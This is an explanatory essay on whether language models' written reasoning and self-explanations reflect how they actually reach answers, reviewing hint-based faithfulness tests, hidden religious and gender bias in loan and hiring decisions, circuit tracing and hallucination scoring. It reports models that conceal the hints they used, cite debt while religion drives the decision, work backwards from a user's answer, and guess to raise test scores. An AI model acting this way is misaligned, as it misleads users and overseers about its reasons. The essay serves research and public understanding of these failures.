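In most of the experiments on reliance, the explanation came from a researcher or a separate method such as LIME, but a chatbot writes its own. A loan officer who asks a chatbot to assess an application gets a decision and a paragraph of reasons. The language model behind the chatbot produces both by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its training text included vast numbers of human explanations, so the reasons usually sound convincing, but nothing guarantees that they played any part in the decision.

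Model-written reasons take two forms. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A self-explanation is a model's account of its answer, often requested by the user afterwards. Since 2024, companies have trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, which makes them much better at mathematics and other hard problems. There is more reason to expect a chain of thought to be faithful, because the model's later words depend partly on its earlier ones, so the written steps can be part of the calculation. But the model might have given the same answer without them.

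*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. One of its examples is a model that adds up the 5, 12 and 13 cm sides of a right triangle.

| Condition | What it requires | How the triangle answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | Someone deletes a step and the answer stays the same |
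| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the steps | The model copies a wrong total of 32 cm from the user's question |
| Completeness | The text includes every important cause | The text does not mention that the user supplied the total |
| Soundness | The steps are correct reasoning | The text gives the longest side as 16, then uses 13 without a correction |

The last condition, soundness, fits less well than the others because a faithful account of a bad calculation would include the mistake. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly necessary.

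They also had a language model sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, from April 2024 to June 2025, to estimate how many researchers treat that reasoning as faithful anyway. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect what the model did. In medicine the share was 40%, though that is only 14 of 35 papers.

### Planted hints

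Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a cue that should not affect the answer to a question, then checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and three colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with such cues. In one version, the question followed worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. In another, the user suggested an answer. The models often followed the cues and wrote plausible arguments for wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

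Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, or a note saying that someone had obtained the answer without permission. They counted only cases where the hint changed the model's answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning mentioned using the hint in 50 of those, it would score 25%.

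Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Scores also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Three automated classification methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

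Most people who use a chatbot read its answer and skip the reasoning, if they can see it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, therefore took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the reasoning and the answer text separately for words related to that hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
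| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score in the first study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer in 92.5% of these cases. Models that followed a professor's opinion usually mentioned the professor in both the reasoning and the final answer, while those that used an answer obtained without permission usually mentioned it only in the reasoning. Young suggests that training may cause the gap between reasoning and answers, since rewarding a model only for its final answers does little to encourage it to repeat the hint there.

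The word search is crude. For some hints, it counted common words such as "source", "sequence" and "consistent", which a long chain of thought about genetics might well contain for other reasons, so the reasoning probably acknowledged the hint less often than the search counted. But the gap between the two texts is so large that a better search would be unlikely to eliminate it.

### When an explanation leaves something out

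Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model performs a huge number of calculations at once, so any readable summary must omit most of them. Similarly, a doctor who explains a diagnosis by the patient's fever and cough may not mention that a nurse had already suggested pneumonia, but the symptoms may still have influenced the diagnosis.

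Researchers ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on those explanations. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed. By this standard, more than 20% of the explanations that the hint test had classed as unfaithful were faithful in many of the comparisons, and up to 60% in one. Another test made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning, and it classed more than half of the explanations as faithful for some models.

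Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. If n answers follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen answers mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model, this chance came close to 90% with 16 answers when the hint was a professor's opinion. For hints in metadata or in visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

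The first result is good evidence that the model could produce a fuller explanation, but weaker evidence that users get one. A model that mentions the hint one time in ten would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). But a loan applicant gets only one letter, which would omit the hint nine times out of ten.

Still, the objection weakens the claim that chains of thought play no part in how a model reaches its answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness and that reasoning on hard tasks may be a real part of the computation, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. Whether an omission matters surely depends on what the model omitted. An applicant doesn't need to see most of the arithmetic behind a decision, but does need to know if religion affected it.

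*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers, and different reasons for them, when asked the same question more than once. It argues that existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because they treat a single output as conclusive.

### Loans, job applications and predictions

Because planted hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences in ordinary decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, they had seven models screen job, loan and university applications. They used a program to suggest factors that might affect the decisions and to write two versions of each application that differed in one factor. For pairs that got different decisions, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning cited that factor.

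One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In the hiring task, several models favoured women or applicants with names common among black Americans by about three to five percentage points, also without citing gender or race in their reasoning.

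These effects are small and some are uncertain, since a third had confidence intervals that included zero. The results exclude many other factors because the models did cite them. But an applicant who received the paragraph about debts could not have discovered the influence of religion from it. In Europe, a bank that sent such a paragraph would probably not meet the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied".

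Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. This is close to one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests, in which people predict a model's output, except that here the observers were other language models. An observer saw, for example, a model's verdict on whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted its verdict on a patient who differed in one or two respects. It did this with and without the model's explanation. The score is

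(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The score is the share of an observer's errors that the explanations remove. If they raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove nine of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 30%. The 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The explanations therefore seem to contain information about the particular model that a well-informed observer could not have guessed.

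Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The two studies are compatible, because an explanation that cites debt and income will predict most loan decisions correctly even if religion changes one in 27. A company that wants to know roughly how its model behaves can therefore learn something from the explanations. But an investigator looking for discrimination needs to change the applications and compare the decisions, much as ProPublica compared scores with arrests.

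Developers have become more confident in their models' written reasoning. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic conceded, in a passage quoted by Mayne and colleagues, that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful. In 2026, it called the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". That claim is about how well the reasoning predicts what the model does, which is easier to check than whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

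### Tracing a computation

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little from reading the numbers one at a time.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This second model uses 30 million "features", which often correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a given question, the researchers graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin.

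Because the graph was drawn from an imitation of Haiku, it was only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. To test it, the researchers suppressed Haiku's own features for Texas and activated those for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The best-known case is the sum 36 + 59. Inside Haiku, one path estimated the total at roughly 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another path determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the sum, its answer described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens.

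That description gives a correct method of addition, but Haiku used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and it developed its own method of adding because that method produced right answers in training. The example concerns one small model that described its method after answering. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, those steps may well be part of the calculation.

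In another case, Haiku wrote its reasoning before the answer. A user asked for a calculation that involved multiplying a cosine by five, and mentioned having got 4. Haiku could not work out the cosine, wrote that it was 0.8, and arrived at 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find the value it needed. The text alone looks like an ordinary calculation that happens to agree with the user.

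Tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among those successes. Even in these cases, the graph captured only a small part of what the model did. The imitation does not match the original model exactly, and the researchers did not try to explain attention, which moves information from one word to another. A bank could not use this method to check each of its loan decisions.

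Some of these gaps narrowed in 2026. By May, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, had announced a form of tracing that includes attention. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal concepts that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought. They removed these concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Shared concepts did not always drive the answer, so their presence alone does not show that an explanation is faithful.

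Other researchers have changed the models themselves. Barez and colleagues describe work on networks that are easier to trace because they have far fewer connections. This is close to Rudin's proposal to build readable models from the start. Rudin disputes that there is a trade-off between readability and performance for tables of data, but there seems to be one here. A sparse network has to be much larger than an ordinary one to perform as well, which is currently impractical for leading language models.

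The new method with the most readable output turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes a set of activations in words, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The reconstruction scores 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. Trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

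The method helped Anthropic find a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned a user whose first language was really Russian. This led the team to training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

The descriptions can also be false. For a text about a dynasty, a description might include a king whom the text never mentions. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activations, and a false detail does not necessarily make the reconstruction worse. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm them by other means. A fluent description of a model's activations needs checking just as the model's own explanation does, because both are text produced by a language model.

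### From accuracy to factuality

A chatbot's answer may contain 30 statements, 25 of them true, so it can't simply be marked right or wrong like a classifier's output. Researchers therefore often measure factuality, the share of a model's factual statements that agree with a reliable source. Fluent but false statements are commonly called hallucinations. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues split biographies written by language models into single facts, checked each against Wikipedia, and found that it supported 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies.

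A chatbot can also decline to answer. Suppose that two models answer 100 questions.

| | Always answers | Often declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 60 |
| Wrong | 35 | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 60% |

The first model is more accurate, but most people would rather get medical advice from the second. Real models show the same split. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Anthropic's June 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the models tested for how many facts it could recall, but 15th for admitting ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer.

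In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that a model's first stage of training inevitably produces some errors, even if the training text contains none. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only memorize it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

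Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never scores worse than declining on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A guess then earns on average

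p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake costs three points. The model that always answers would score 65 − 3 × 35 = −40, and the model that often declines would score 60 − 3 × 10 = 30.

OpenAI used two of its own models to illustrate the problem on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini would rank first by accuracy, because it answered 24% of the questions correctly and a small version of GPT-5 answered 22%. But o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time, while the GPT-5 model was wrong only 26% of the time because it declined about half the questions.

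The argument's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing comes from tests. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and people may prefer a confident answer to "I don't know". The proposed scoring helps only if a model is generally more confident when it is more likely to be right.

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This differs from calibrated trust, which is a property of the user rather than the model. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that gives 50% confidence to every answer on a yes-or-no test and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance.

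### How users respond to fluent answers

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if its wording does not express its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to factual questions and the models' explanations, then asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers.

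People overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although those answers were no more accurate and the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, adding phrases of doubt where it was low. With these explanations, people estimated the models' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information about their reliability that was missing from their usual explanations.

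The way an AI system words its doubt can affect how much people rely on it. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional search engine that gave AI-written answers. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with those answers less often, had less confidence in the system and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Accuracy seemed to improve because participants followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some.

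Phrases like "I'm not sure" help most when they appear in answers that are likely to be wrong. If a chatbot began every reply with such a phrase, users couldn't tell from it which replies to check, and they would probably soon stop noticing it.

Kim and several of the same colleagues tested explanations in a 2025 experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong, as in many earlier experiments with other programs. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources let people check an answer outside the model, and people can spot a contradiction without expertise. A developer who trained a model to write smoother explanations, but not more accurate answers, could therefore remove one of the few signs of error that lay people notice.

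These experiments used factual questions with known answers, and the results did not affect anyone's health. In practice, people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well enough to judge the answers. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 2023 study of simulated legal cases in which ChatGPT's answers often led lay people to trust it too much.

### Eighteen definitions of trust

Steyvers measured people's estimates of accuracy, and Kim measured confidence and agreement. Many writers would call all of these trust. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues found definitions of trust or trustworthiness for language models in 18 papers, and those definitions differ on even more basic matters.

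| What the definition describes | Examples |
|---|---|
| A person's willingness or belief | Willingness to be vulnerable; belief that an AI agent will help in an uncertain situation |
| A property of the system | Resistance to attack; avoiding false answers when evidence is lacking |
| An impression of a text | Belief that a statement is accurate; the perceived realism of content |

Some of the 18 entries are hardly definitions. One equates improving trust with understanding how a neural network behaves. The last rejects the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it can make AI seem human, an objection close to Ryan's.

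Most of the definitions include an expectation that the output will be reliable or credible. The fuller ones add that the user is vulnerable or uncertain, an idea from Mayer and colleagues or from Lee and See. Two repeat Lee and See's definition almost word for word, with an AI agent in place of the automation. Definitions that describe only a system or a text usually leave out vulnerability, so a company could meet them without asking what its users stand to lose.

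Benevolence remains the hardest part of trust to apply to software. One paper warns that doing so treats technology as a person. Another divides trust into a cognitive part, based on whether the answers are accurate, and an affective part, based on the user's belief that the system considers their interests. A chatbot could easily increase affective trust by writing sympathetic replies, without becoming more accurate. A third paper adds predictability to ability, benevolence and integrity. This makes sense for language models, which, unlike the controllers in a simulated juice plant, can give different answers to the same question.

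Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also collected 20 strategies for making language models more trustworthy. These include chain of thought and self-explanations, which they associate with explainability. The hint tests and the loan decisions suggest that these two methods should count as explainability strategies only where someone has checked that the explanations are faithful.
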